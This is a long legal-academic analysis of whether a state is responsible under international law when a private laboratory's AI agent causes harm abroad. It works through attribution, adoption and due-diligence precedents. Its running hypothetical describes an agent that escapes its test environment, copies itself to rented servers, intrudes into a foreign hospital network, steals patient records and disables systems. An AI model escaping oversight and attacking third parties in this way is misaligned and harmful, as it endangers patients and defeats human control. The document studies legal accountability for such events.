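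A state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it founded or owns the company. International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, including a government shareholder, unless the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. After the 1979 revolution, a tribunal settled claims between Iran and the United States. In one case, a state-owned oil company had in effect taken over an American firm's property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran because the company was exercising public powers or because the state had used its control to achieve a particular result.

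Article 7 does not extend to private people who go beyond a state's instructions. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private person does not, in general, take on the risk that the person will carry them out unlawfully. The Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct that was "really incidental to the mission" from conduct that clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control of the operation when the people acted, their conduct is attributable to the state even if they ignored particular instructions.

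In 1925, arbitrators held the United States liable for looting by the civilian crew of the *Zafiro*, a merchant ship its navy had used to carry supplies during the Spanish-American War. The crew had gone ashore in the Philippines and looted property belonging to a British company. Nobody had ordered the looting, but the arbitrators found the United States liable largely because the officers in charge had let the crew ashore without proper supervision. B might compare this to officials who connect an untested agent to the internet and stop watching it. The comparison is limited because the award mixes attribution with negligence in a way that later courts have avoided, and because the navy already had the ship under its command.

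### From subsidy to nationalisation

A government can be involved with a laboratory in many ways without running it. The table gives the likely answer for eight kinds of involvement, assuming the agent is still under the laboratory's control. The last column applies the overall control test by analogy, because the Yugoslavia tribunal devised that test for armed groups.

| Link between A and the laboratory | Public powers (Article 5) | Instructions or effective control (Article 8) | Overall control |
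|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | No | No | No |
| Licence | No | No | No |
| Pre-release testing | No | Only for tests run on A's instructions | No |
| Defence contract | Only if the law delegates a public function | Only for tasks A orders | Only if A also helps to plan and supervise the work |
| Officials on site | No | Only for runs they direct | Possible |
| Order to build the system | No | For the building, but not usually for later harm | Possible |
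| Order to run the operation | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Nationalisation | Only for public powers | Not through ownership alone | Likely if A also directs the work |

The easiest case is a subsidy, which does not by itself make a company's conduct attributable to the state. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' conduct merely because it had supported them heavily. Similarly, State A can pay for the laboratory's chips and electricity without having any say in what the laboratory's staff do on a particular day.

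A regulator can stop the laboratory's work by withdrawing its licence, but in *Nicaragua* the ICJ looked for control that the state had actually exercised. Licensing an industry is also the kind of general regulation that the Commission excluded from Article 5. And if strict licensing turned every accident at the laboratory into A's own act, A could reduce its legal exposure by regulating less, which would leave B in greater danger.

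When officials test a model before its release, the tests are A's conduct under Article 4, but the company's later decision to release the model is not. The case is harder when officials ask the company to run the test for them with the safeguards switched off. The company is acting on A's instructions during that test, and A would have difficulty denying responsibility for an intrusion that results from the missing safeguards.

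Defence contracts with AI companies are already common. Just Security reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their models and other capabilities available on classified systems. It also cites press reports that in June Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, deploy the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. If the agency's own staff operate the model, that is the conduct of the United States under the rules on state organs. If Anthropic's engineers operated it on the agency's orders, Article 8 would apply. Neither arrangement would make Anthropic's separate training of its commercial products an act of the United States.

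Boutin argues that states are responsible when they develop or buy military AI without ensuring that it is designed to comply with their international obligations. On her view, a ministry that bought an unsafe agent could be responsible for the purchase, whoever was operating the agent when it failed. B would still have to identify an obligation that the purchase breached, and outside the laws of war that may be hard to find.

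Stationing officials inside the laboratory brings A closer to controlling it, but does not establish control by itself. An official who approves each test, chooses its target and can change the agent's instructions is directing the laboratory, while an inspector who reads the logs and reports to the capital is only monitoring it. A joint committee that sets the laboratory's research plan for the year and reviews its progress would fall between the two. Its role in planning and supervision might meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, but would not meet the ICJ's unless the committee had directed the run that went wrong. Even if A did not control the laboratory, its officials' knowledge of the danger may be evidence that it failed to take care.

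When A orders a laboratory to build a system, the laboratory acts on A's instructions in building it. If A had told the laboratory to test the system only on a closed network, and it escaped, A would rely on the rule that a state does not assume the risk of private people carrying out lawful instructions unlawfully. That would be a good defence if A had ordered a medical research tool. It would be weaker if A had ordered an agent that could find its own way through defended networks, and had set a deadline that left no time to build proper barriers, because B could then argue that an escape was incidental to the mission. If A had told the laboratory to train the agent against real foreign networks, A would have little defence, because it would have asked for the intrusions.

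An order to run an operation meets the test under either court's approach. Suppose A tells the laboratory to break into a criminal group's server in B, and the agent does so through a hospital's network. The hospital intrusion is an integral part of the operation even though nobody in A mentioned hospitals. If the agent finishes the task and then starts taking money from a bank, A has a stronger argument that the theft clearly went beyond the mission.

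Whether nationalisation makes a company's conduct attributable to A depends on its form. If A buys all the shares but leaves the company with its own board, the company remains a separate legal person, and B must still show that A used its ownership to bring about the conduct or that the company was exercising public powers. If A dissolves the company and moves its staff into a ministry, they become part of a state organ, and Article 4 applies to everything they do in that capacity, including work they do badly. An order from A for a single operation can therefore make that operation attributable to A even when owning the whole company would not.

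### A system that nobody controls

The harm in the hospital case happens after the agent has left its test environment, when nobody may be able to direct it. Article 8 covers a person's conduct under the state's instructions, direction or control. The Commission excluded conduct that was only peripheral to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". It was writing about people, but the phrase also describes an escaped agent well.

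In *Nicaragua*, the question was whether the United States controlled the contras, who were people capable of taking orders. With an AI company, a claimant must prove both that A controlled the company and that the company controlled its agent. A could command every employee and still lack effective control over the attack on the hospital, because the employees themselves had no control over it.

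The overall control test is looser but does not remove this difficulty. The Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned that members of an organised group act within its hierarchy, so a state that controls the group can be responsible for the acts of members it never instructed. An agent that has copied itself to rented servers and no longer receives messages from the laboratory has left the laboratory's hierarchy.

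Instructions are more useful to B, because A need not still be giving them when the harm occurs. If A orders the laboratory to release an agent that will spread through B's networks and disable them, the attack is A's act even if nobody can recall the agent afterwards. A decided on the attack and used the laboratory to carry it out. On Mačák's reading, instructions are a separate standard, so B would not have to prove any control over the agent. But the instructions must cover the attack, and in most escapes nobody has asked for one.

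B can also complain about the release itself, as it could if a ministry had run the agent. If A directed the laboratory's staff in starting the run and giving the agent its access, B can treat the release as the conduct and the damage to the hospital as its effect. Article 14 of the ILC Articles allows this because a completed act can breach an obligation at the moment the state performs it, "even if its effects continue". B would have to identify an obligation that the release itself breached, and prove that the release caused the damage before claiming reparation for it.

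This argument works only if A ordered or directed the run. If the laboratory started it for its own commercial reasons, the redefined conduct still results from a private decision. That is true even if A could have stopped the run, because control under Article 8 must be exercised. An unused power to intervene bears instead on the duty to prevent harm.

### Adoption after the event

Article 11 does not require the state to have controlled the agent when the harm occurred, so it can apply even though the agent had escaped. The leading example is *Tehran Hostages*, in which the occupation of the embassy began as private conduct and later became an act of the Iranian state.

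A few days before the militants stormed the embassy on 4 November 1979, Khomeini had called on students to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel. The Court declined to read such general declarations as authority for seizing the embassy. Khomeini congratulated the militants afterwards, but this did not change the independent and unofficial character of their attack. At this stage Iran was responsible only for its own failure to act.

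On 17 November, Khomeini decreed that the hostages would remain captive until the United States handed over the former Shah and his property. The Court held that, from then on, the occupation was an act of the Iranian state and the militants were its agents.

The Commission concluded from the case that a state must clearly and unequivocally identify the conduct and make it its own, in words or by its actions. Approving of the conduct or admitting that it happened is not enough, because governments often endorse things in a general way without meaning to take responsibility for them. If A's president went on television and admired the laboratory's agent for getting past B's defences, that would probably not make the intrusion A's act, and neither would a statement that the agent came from A.

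The ICJ was similarly cautious in the Bosnian case, although the dispute there was over an admission and not over Article 11. Serbia's Council of Ministers had issued a statement after the broadcast of a video showing members of the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit, killing Muslim prisoners. The majority regarded the statement as political. Al-Khasawneh called it a clear admission of guilt, according to the Court's summary, and complained that the Court had given legal weight to such statements before. After this decision, a government can probably condemn the escape of a laboratory's AI system, and even apologise for it, without adopting the conduct as its own.

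According to the commentary, a state can also accept responsibility for conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regretted, provided that its intention to do so is clear. A might do this to preserve good relations with B. If A offered to pay the hospital's bills but said that it was paying as a gesture and admitted nothing, the offer would not be an adoption of the conduct.

It is less clear whether a state adopts an agent's conduct by using what the agent stole. Suppose the agent copied the hospital's patient records before disabling the network, and A's intelligence service obtained them. The capture of Adolf Eichmann is a partial comparison. A group of Israelis seized him in Buenos Aires in May 1960, and Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, described them as volunteers. Israel then kept him and put him on trial. The Commission suggests that this may be an example of adoption, but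 adds that the captors may have been acting on Israel's instructions from the start.

Israel acted publicly, and it could not have tried Eichmann without the capture. An intelligence service that quietly reads a stolen file has benefited from the theft but has not clearly chosen to treat it as its own. B would have a better claim if A announced that it held the records, refused to return them and demanded something in exchange, which would resemble Khomeini's use of the hostages. A's own use of the records might also be a separate wrong, whether or not A had adopted the theft.

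A's refusal to shut the system down could also be adoption, depending on why A refused. If A has no power to shut it down, the refusal is not evidence of adoption. If A could order the laboratory to close the agent's account but does nothing for a week because two ministries cannot agree, it has neglected B's interests, which falls under the duty to prevent harm. If A instead decides that the agent should stay in B's networks because the access is useful, it has adopted the conduct, as Iran did on 17 November. If A ordered the laboratory to keep the agent running, Article 8 would also apply to whatever the agent did from then on, as long as the laboratory could still direct it.

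If A adopted the attack only after the hospital's computers were working again, B would need the adoption to apply retroactively, since there would be no continuing harm for it to cover. The Tehran judgment did not settle whether adoption has this effect, because Iran was already responsible to the United States for the earlier period on another ground. The Commission sees good reason to give adoption retroactive effect when it is unequivocal and unqualified. It relies on a 1956 arbitration over lighthouses in Crete, in which Greece was liable partly because it had endorsed and continued a breach of contract that began before Crete became Greek.

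A state may adopt only part of an AI agent's conduct, because Article 11 applies "if and to the extent" that the state adopts it. State A might keep the agent's access to the patient records but disown the shutdown that harmed the patients. State B could then treat the access as A's act if keeping it broke an obligation. To hold A responsible for the shutdown, B would have to show that A had failed to prevent it.

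## Must a state stop private AI systems on its territory from harming other states?

If the laboratory's conduct cannot be attributed to A, B must show that A had a duty to stop the agent, or at least to warn B. No widely accepted treaty sets out what a state must do when an AI agent escapes from a private laboratory, so B has to rely on older, more general law. Lawyers usually start with Corfu Channel, a case about sea mines, and Trail Smelter, a case about smoke.

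### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from the port of Corfu through the strait between the Greek island and Albania. The British navy had cleared the channel in 1944, checked it twice in early 1945 and found no mines. Off the Bay of Saranda the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The *Volage* took her in tow, struck another, and still brought her back to Corfu. By the British count, 44 officers and men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines of a German type in the same channel, and the Court found that the mines the ships struck had come from that minefield.

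In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Albania had laid the mines or had connived with whoever did. Britain hardly tried to prove the first claim, since Albania had no navy and only a few launches and motor boats. For the second, it relied on Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers. The ships sailed around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent experts to the port to check but still found the evidence insufficient, because some of it was hearsay and so grave a charge against a state required more certainty. A treaty of alliance between Albania and Yugoslavia did not show that they had committed a crime together. The Court concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

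Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court inferred this chiefly because Albania was watching the strait closely at the time and the minelayers must have worked for at least two hours within sight of its lookout posts. The Court would not presume knowledge merely because the waters were Albania's.

Albania's counsel had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn shipping. The Court held that Albania should have announced the minefield and warned the approaching ships. It relied on general principles because the 1907 convention on naval mines that Britain had invoked applied in wartime. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists three such principles: humanity, which is even more exacting in peace than in war; the freedom of maritime communication; and the obligation of all states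 not to let their territory knowingly be used against the rights of others. Lawyers cite the third far more often than the others. The judges found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

Britain had claimed £875,000 for the two ships and for pensions and other costs arising from the deaths and injuries. In a separate judgment that December, the Court awarded £843,947. Albania took no part in those proceedings and paid nothing for more than forty years, until the two governments agreed on $2 million in 1992. Albania's wrong was failing to warn, but the award covered the damage from the explosions, so a state that fails to warn a neighbour can owe as much as one that attacks it.

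If A's officials learned that the agent was moving through B's networks and kept quiet for fear of embarrassment, the case would be very close to *Corfu Channel*. In the original hospital case, where no official knew, B would have to argue that A ought to have known.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, offer B a broad argument. They accept that a state breaks the *Corfu Channel* duty only if it knew or should have known of the harmful act. But they argue that a state may be taken to know of harm that results from using AI in situations it was not trained for, because it is well documented that AI can fail in them. Their example is a company in state A that uses facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B whom the software was never trained to recognise. This goes further than the Court did in 1949. The Court relied on Albania's knowledge of a particular minefield in a particular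 channel, not on general knowledge that mines are dangerous. A's awareness that agents sometimes escape is closer to that general knowledge.

### The smelter at Trail

The other case concerned a private zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. In a 1935 convention Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal of three arbitrators to deal with the rest. In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 for damage from 1932 to 1937, according to InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties.

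The famous second award, in 1941, declared that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and the injury is clearly proved. The award appears in UNRIAA, a UN collection of arbitral decisions, as *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952). The tribunal found no new damage since October 1937, but it placed the smelter under a permanent system of controls.

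Environmental lawyers treat the Trail Smelter arbitration as the founding case on harm across borders, but the 1935 convention behind it limits its value as a precedent. Canada had already assumed responsibility for the damage in that convention, which also required the tribunal to apply American law as well as international law and to seek a solution fair to everyone concerned. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution, and nobody had cited one on water pollution. It therefore relied on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states, including Georgia's suit against copper smelters in Tennessee.

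The tribunal also held Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter". This goes further than the ILC Articles. The simplest explanation is that Canada had accepted this responsibility by treaty, and B has no such treaty with A.

The tribunal also said that, apart from the convention, Canada had a duty to see that the smelter's conduct met Canada's international obligations. It found that earlier decisions, going back to the *Alabama* arbitration over warships that British yards built for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, rested on the principle that a state must protect other states from injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. The tribunal thought the real difficulty was deciding which acts count as injurious.

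The Trail Smelter tribunal cited a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure sued neighbouring Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory. The federal court stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Argovia had improved the range, and said that Soleure went too far in demanding that all danger disappear. The range is a closer comparison to an AI laboratory than the smelter is, because the smelter harmed its neighbours while working as intended, whereas a range or a laboratory harms them when something gets out.

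Neither losing state contested the principle, which weakens both cases as authority for a general duty. Albania denied that it had known of the mines, and Canada never questioned the duty to protect other states. A government's concession against its own interest is fair evidence that states accept a rule, but these concessions also meant that neither tribunal had to define the limits of the duty.

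### Three readings of the duty

On the widest reading, a state must try to prevent any serious harm that people on its territory do to another state. The 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment supports this, since the Court referred to the rights of other states without limiting them to ships or coastlines. So does the 1928 *Island of Palmas* award, in which the arbitrator wrote that a state must protect the rights of other states within its territory. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer 2024) describes the duty as a general rule of customary law and extends it to non-physical harm and to harm that builds up from many small incidents.

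A narrower reading confines the duty to environmental or other physical harm. Most of the later cases in which the ICJ developed the duty concerned the environment. *Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina, and the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change again referred to significant harm to the environment. On this view, the judges in 1949 were deciding a case about mines, and governments have since agreed to a duty of prevention only for pollution and similar dangers.

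*Pulp Mills* weighs against this narrow reading. The ICJ said in that case that the rule on preventing environmental damage had its origins in the diligence a state owes in its territory, and it quoted *Corfu Channel*. If the environmental rule grew out of a general one, its development is not evidence that the general rule no longer exists. The narrow reading is easier to defend if it claims only that the rule's detailed content, such as impact assessments, was developed for pollution and may not apply in other fields.

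Coco and Dias propose a third reading, in which international law contains a "patchwork" of separate duties rather than a single duty of due diligence, and many of these duties share due diligence as their standard of care. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires them to prevent marine pollution. The laws of war and human rights law contain other such duties. Coco and Dias argue that what a state must do about a given harm matters more than whether due diligence is a principle or an obligation.

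Their patchwork covers almost as much as the first reading because it includes two duties that apply generally. One is the *Corfu Channel* duty, under which B must show an act contrary to its rights that A knew of or should have known of. The other is the no-harm principle, which grew largely out of *Trail Smelter* and requires a state to prevent significant harm across its borders as far as is feasible. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The no-harm principle can apply even when the activity is lawful, and a risk of harm can be enough to require A to take care.

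Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the no-harm principle only when harm has occurred and the state then fails to compensate the victim, so their version of the principle helps B less than it first appears. It also comes close to letting a careless state escape a duty of prevention by paying compensation. Kreuzer does not treat harm as an element of the wrong. Under the ILC Articles, whether a breach requires harm depends on the particular obligation, and the authorities on the no-harm principle do not settle whether it does.

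The patchwork reading seems the best of the three because it requires B to name the obligation that A has broken, as any court would. It also shows where B's case is weak, which depends on what the agent did to the hospital.

### Stolen data and broken services

In 2001, the year it finished the ILC Articles, the International Law Commission also adopted draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. These are the fullest statement of the no-harm principle. They apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to other states "through their physical consequences". The Commission explained that it included this limit to keep the topic manageable and to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policies. Without it, the rules might have covered a rise in one country's interest rates that ruined exporters in a neighbouring country.

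If the agent only copies the hospital's patient records, the Prevention Articles do not apply, however much distress or blackmail follows, because the consequences are not physical. If it shuts down the hospital's network and a patient dies because surgeons cannot operate, the harm is physical, but it was caused by instructions sent over a network. A could say that the Commission had in mind physical things that cross a border and do damage, such as fumes, floodwater and radiation. B could reply that the test is whether the consequences are physical, as a death or a wrecked machine is. B's argument is stronger where people are hurt or equipment breaks. A's is stronger if the agent knocks out a payment service for a day and shops lose money, because that is very close to the economic harm that the Commission excluded.

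Coco and Dias answer that the limit was a practical one for that text, and that custom goes further. They say the Commission's special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to reduce the topic to ecology or to physical uses of territory. They also list cases in which states or judges have recognised non-physical harm, such as revenue lost when a boundary was drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the anxiety came from a physical danger, the boundary example has little to do with a hazardous activity, and none of the three resembles the copying of a file.

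One of the cited treaties, the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, is more useful to B. It obliges members to act to prevent electrical installations of all kinds from disrupting telecommunications in other member states, even if the disruption causes no physical damage. But it protects only telecommunications, and its drafters were probably thinking of interference between pieces of equipment, so a tribunal would have to interpret it generously to apply it to an AI agent in a hospital network.

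The *Corfu Channel* duty does not require physical harm, but the agent's act must be contrary to B's rights. International law does not generally prohibit espionage. If A's own spies could copy the records without breaking any obligation to B, it is hard to see why the same copying by a private laboratory's agent would violate B's rights. The French view of sovereignty online would give B a right against such copying, but on the British view B would have to show coercion. A claim about stolen data therefore depends on an unresolved dispute about sovereignty and is weaker than a claim about a disabled hospital.

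### Does anyone have to have done wrong?

A might object that nobody committed an "act" against B, because the laboratory's staff meant no harm and software has no obligations under international law.

In *Corfu Channel* the Court never identified the minelayers or their motive. The considerations of humanity on which it relied do not depend on anyone intending harm, and Albania would probably still have had to warn ships if a storm had carried old wartime mines into the channel. Similarly, the owners of the Trail smelter were running a lawful business. Coco and Dias apply the no-harm principle to a similar case, in which a test of AI-powered robots in one state causes significant harm in another. Human rights law is clearer still, since the European Court of Human Rights held in *Budayeva* (2008) that a state's duty to protect life applied to a natural disaster, in that case mudslides in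 Russia.

A's objection has some force against the last of the three principles in the 1949 judgment, which refers to using territory for "acts". But someone at the laboratory started the agent and gave it its access, so B can still point to human conduct. The sensible test is whether the effect on B would have violated B's rights if A had caused it directly, which does not depend on whether an agent can act in a legal sense.

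### What governments accept in cyberspace

The closest thing to an agreed text comes from groups of government experts that the UN convened on digital security. In 2015, one group, with experts from twenty states including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, listed voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with digital technology.

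Taken literally, the norm would not cover an escaped commercial AI agent, since private companies do not ordinarily commit internationally wrongful acts. In 2021, a larger group of experts explained the norm more broadly and mentioned private actors. They said that a state that learns of such activity, or is notified of it in good faith, should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it. They did not expect a state to monitor everything on its networks, and they added that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it came from the state's territory.

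The norm is not binding, and Kreuzer criticises the groups for using language that only urges states to act. But the norm does not rule out a binding duty. In 2021 a UN working group open to all member states said that such norms do not replace or alter states' existing obligations.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) treats the duty as law. Independent experts wrote the manual at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it binds no government. Under the manual, a state must exercise due diligence so that its territory is not used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences, even without physical damage. Most of the experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures before any particular operation is in prospect. B could rely on the manual if A ignored an escape that was under way, but hardly at all if A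 had merely failed to inspect its laboratories.

Many governments have taken a similar position. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence as both a principle and an obligation, and Germany and Japan also accepted a legal duty in 2021. The African Union adopted a common position on international law in cyberspace in early 2024, and the European Union and its members issued a declaration that November. Both documents treat due diligence as an obligation. The two organisations have more than 80 member states between them, so it is difficult to call this a minority view.

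The governments that doubt this duty exists include some that matter a great deal for AI. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation. The United Kingdom argued the same year that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule in cyberspace, since states had called norm 13(c) non-binding. New Zealand was not convinced in 2020 that a cyber-specific duty had formed, and a senior Israeli government lawyer took a similar position that December.

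Australia has been more accommodating, though careful in its wording. Its published position is that a state's right to control what happens on its territory comes with a responsibility to see that those activities do not harm others. If a state knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it, it should take reasonable steps to do so. Australia also accepts that no state can prevent all malicious use of its infrastructure. China joined the consensus on norm 13(c), and its official papers on cyberspace centre on state sovereignty. The *Corfu Channel* duty is usually presented as an obligation that comes with sovereignty, but agreeing to a voluntary norm does not commit China to a legal duty.

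These positions reflect a disagreement about method. The sceptics look for state practice and legal conviction specific to cyber activity. Coco and Dias assume that international obligations are technology-neutral, and cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court applied rules that predated those weapons. The second approach seems sounder for a rule as general as this one. Britain won in 1949 on a general principle, without having to prove a custom about minefields of unknown origin. It would need to explain why that principle covered its destroyers but does not cover a hospital's servers.

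Kreuzer traces much of the opposition to the duty to two concerns, that it would turn too much of the internet into a security matter and that poorer states lack the capacity to meet it. Governments were mostly thinking of hackers, whom a state may not know about and may be unable to find without watching everybody. Large AI laboratories are much easier to find, so a government that cannot be expected to search every computer on its territory can still be expected to know who is testing powerful agents. The concerns about surveillance and capacity are therefore much weaker when the host is a rich state with a few advanced developers.

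B's claim is strongest when A knows about a serious, continuing harm and could end it. Kreuzer finds widespread support for a duty to act against harmful operations that are under way or imminent. He also finds states reluctant to commit to a duty to notify, which is odd, because the Court required Albania to do just that. A duty to regulate laboratories before anything goes wrong is much more contested for cyberspace, and the no-harm principle supports it mainly where the feared harm is physical.

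### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI in advance. Their concern is human extinction, which some AI researchers consider possible, though they concede that scientists do not agree on how likely it is.

They begin with the precautionary principle, which they conclude is now a general principle of international law that also applies to AI. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle has since spread to public health, chemicals and food safety.

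They then argue that it not only permits states to act but requires them to. They rely on a 2011 advisory opinion about states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies, issued by the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the UN's law of the sea tribunal. The chamber held that due diligence includes precaution and that a sponsoring state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even where the scientific evidence is insufficient.

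The legal basis for this duty is the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors that treaty, has said that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies. European judges have applied the same right to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. Private companies have no direct obligations here, so the state must regulate and supervise them by law. On one account, the duty also covers threats abroad that originate on the state's territory.

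Anyone defending A would first dispute that precaution is a general principle of international law, and the paper itself reports much of the evidence for that objection. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued a year later that, in general international law, it was confined to the environment. The law of the sea tribunal's 2024 climate opinion strengthened precaution considerably, but only within environmental law. To extend it to software, the paper relies on the declarations' concern with human life and health. That concern is a reason for states to adopt such a rule for AI, but weaker evidence that they have done so.

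The case law on the right to life is also less favourable than the paper suggests. The paper cites *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which people from the Torres Strait complained about rising seas, because the Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away. But the majority did not find a violation of the right to life, because it thought those years left Australia time to act. It upheld the complaint on the rights to home, private and family life and to minority culture. In cases about threats to particular individuals, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk". The paper argues that this test is too restrictive for dangers to society at large. Some cases support that view, but they mostly concern hazards that engineers already understood.

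B's hardest step is to show that A owes human rights duties to patients in B, because human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Human Rights Committee accept that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights refused to go that far in April 2024, when it rejected a climate case that young Portuguese applicants had brought against more than thirty other states. The paper says that the principle "clearly" covers AI threats that originate in another state, but the answer depends on which court or committee hears the case.

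They also recommend human rights law because it has tribunals and monitoring bodies that can hear complaints. That advantage is smaller for the states that host many of the leading AI developers. The United States and the United Kingdom have not accepted individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Committee monitors. The United Kingdom is, however, subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

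Critics such as John McGinnis object on policy grounds that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His view answers the claim that precaution is always irrational, but it does not settle which measures a state must take, and the Rio text requires only cost-effective ones. One government could regulate its laboratories strictly while another funded safety research and imposed almost no rules, and both could claim to have been cautious.

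The precautionary argument applies better to the risk of extinction than to the hospital case. Precaution matters when nobody knows whether a danger is real, and after AISI's test runs in July 2026 no government can say that the danger of agents acting against outsiders is uncertain. In the hospital case, B can therefore rely on ordinary foreseeability. The risk of extinction is still uncertain, but a duty that B could enforce only after extinction would be useless, so its value would have to come from lawsuits and political pressure beforehand.

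Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker version of the principle, which has firmer support. It allows, but does not require, a state to act before the science is settled. In a dispute over a French ban on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. If A restricted its laboratories' tests and a trading partner complained that the rules were based on speculation, A could cite that ruling in its defence.

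## How much must a host state do to meet that duty?

Even if A owed B a duty to keep private AI systems from harming B, B would still have to show that A's efforts fell short. No court has applied due diligence to an AI system. Judges and arbitrators have applied it to warships, pulp mills, deep-sea mining, greenhouse gases and a genocide. The oldest of these cases, about warships, is in some ways the closest to an AI system escaping from a laboratory.

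### The ship that left Liverpool

During the American Civil War, a private shipyard in Liverpool built a ship for the Confederacy, although Britain was neutral. The *Alabama* sailed in 1862, took on her guns in the Azores and captured more than sixty vessels. After the war the United States claimed compensation from Britain, and in 1871 the two governments agreed to let five arbitrators decide the claim.

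In their award of September 1872, which the online law database Trans-Lex reproduces, the arbitrators found that Britain had failed to use due diligence. American diplomats had warned the government while the ship was still under construction, but it took no effective steps in time, and its order to detain her came too late to carry out. After her "escape", as the arbitrators called it, Britain pursued her without success, and its colonies later let her into their ports instead of seizing her. Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold.

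The arbitrators rejected Britain's plea that its law gave it too little power to act. They also held that a Nassau court's release of the *Florida*, another cruiser from Liverpool, did not relieve Britain of responsibility. If A argues that its regulator had no statutory power to halt a dangerous test, or that a court quashed the regulator's order, it will be relying on an argument that failed in 1872.

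They also held that a neutral government had to exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that the warring parties would run if it failed. By that standard, a laboratory that trains agents to break into networks needs much closer supervision than one that builds a medical chatbot.

The arbitrators unanimously held that Britain was not at fault over the departure of the *Shenandoah*, which left London as a merchant vessel, the *Sea King*, and became a raider only afterwards. But the ship later secretly took on recruits in Melbourne, and by three votes to two the arbitrators held Britain responsible for everything it did after leaving that port. A could likewise defend itself if a laboratory with a harmless purpose changed its work without any outward sign, but only until signs appeared.

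The award has weaknesses as a precedent. Britain agreed to be judged by the rules the arbitrators applied, but denied that they had been law during the war. The rules also concerned neutrality, not harm to other states in general. Sir Alexander Cockburn, the British arbitrator, dissented, arguing that a mere error of judgment was not negligence. But even he conceded that Britain had not shown due diligence over the *Alabama*.

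### Knowledge and the means to act

American diplomats could tell Britain which ship to stop and which yard was building it. A government will rarely have such exact information about an AI test. The International Court of Justice dealt with vaguer knowledge in its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, after deciding that the killings were not Serbia's own act.

Under that judgment, a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, even if it is not certain that genocide will occur. The Court concluded that the danger must have been clear to the Yugoslav leadership, although nobody proved that the leadership had heard of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. President Slobodan Milošević knew how deep the hatred in the area ran, and on 14 July 1995 Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, expressed serious concern to him and pressed him to let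 aid organisations in.

The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. These depend chiefly on how much it can influence the people concerned, which varies with distance, political and other links, and what international law allows the state to do. Yugoslavia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb army. Its authorities claimed they had been powerless, but they could not point to a single step they had taken. The Court found that Yugoslavia had breached its duty, and said this would be so even if Yugoslavia had proved that its best efforts would have failed.

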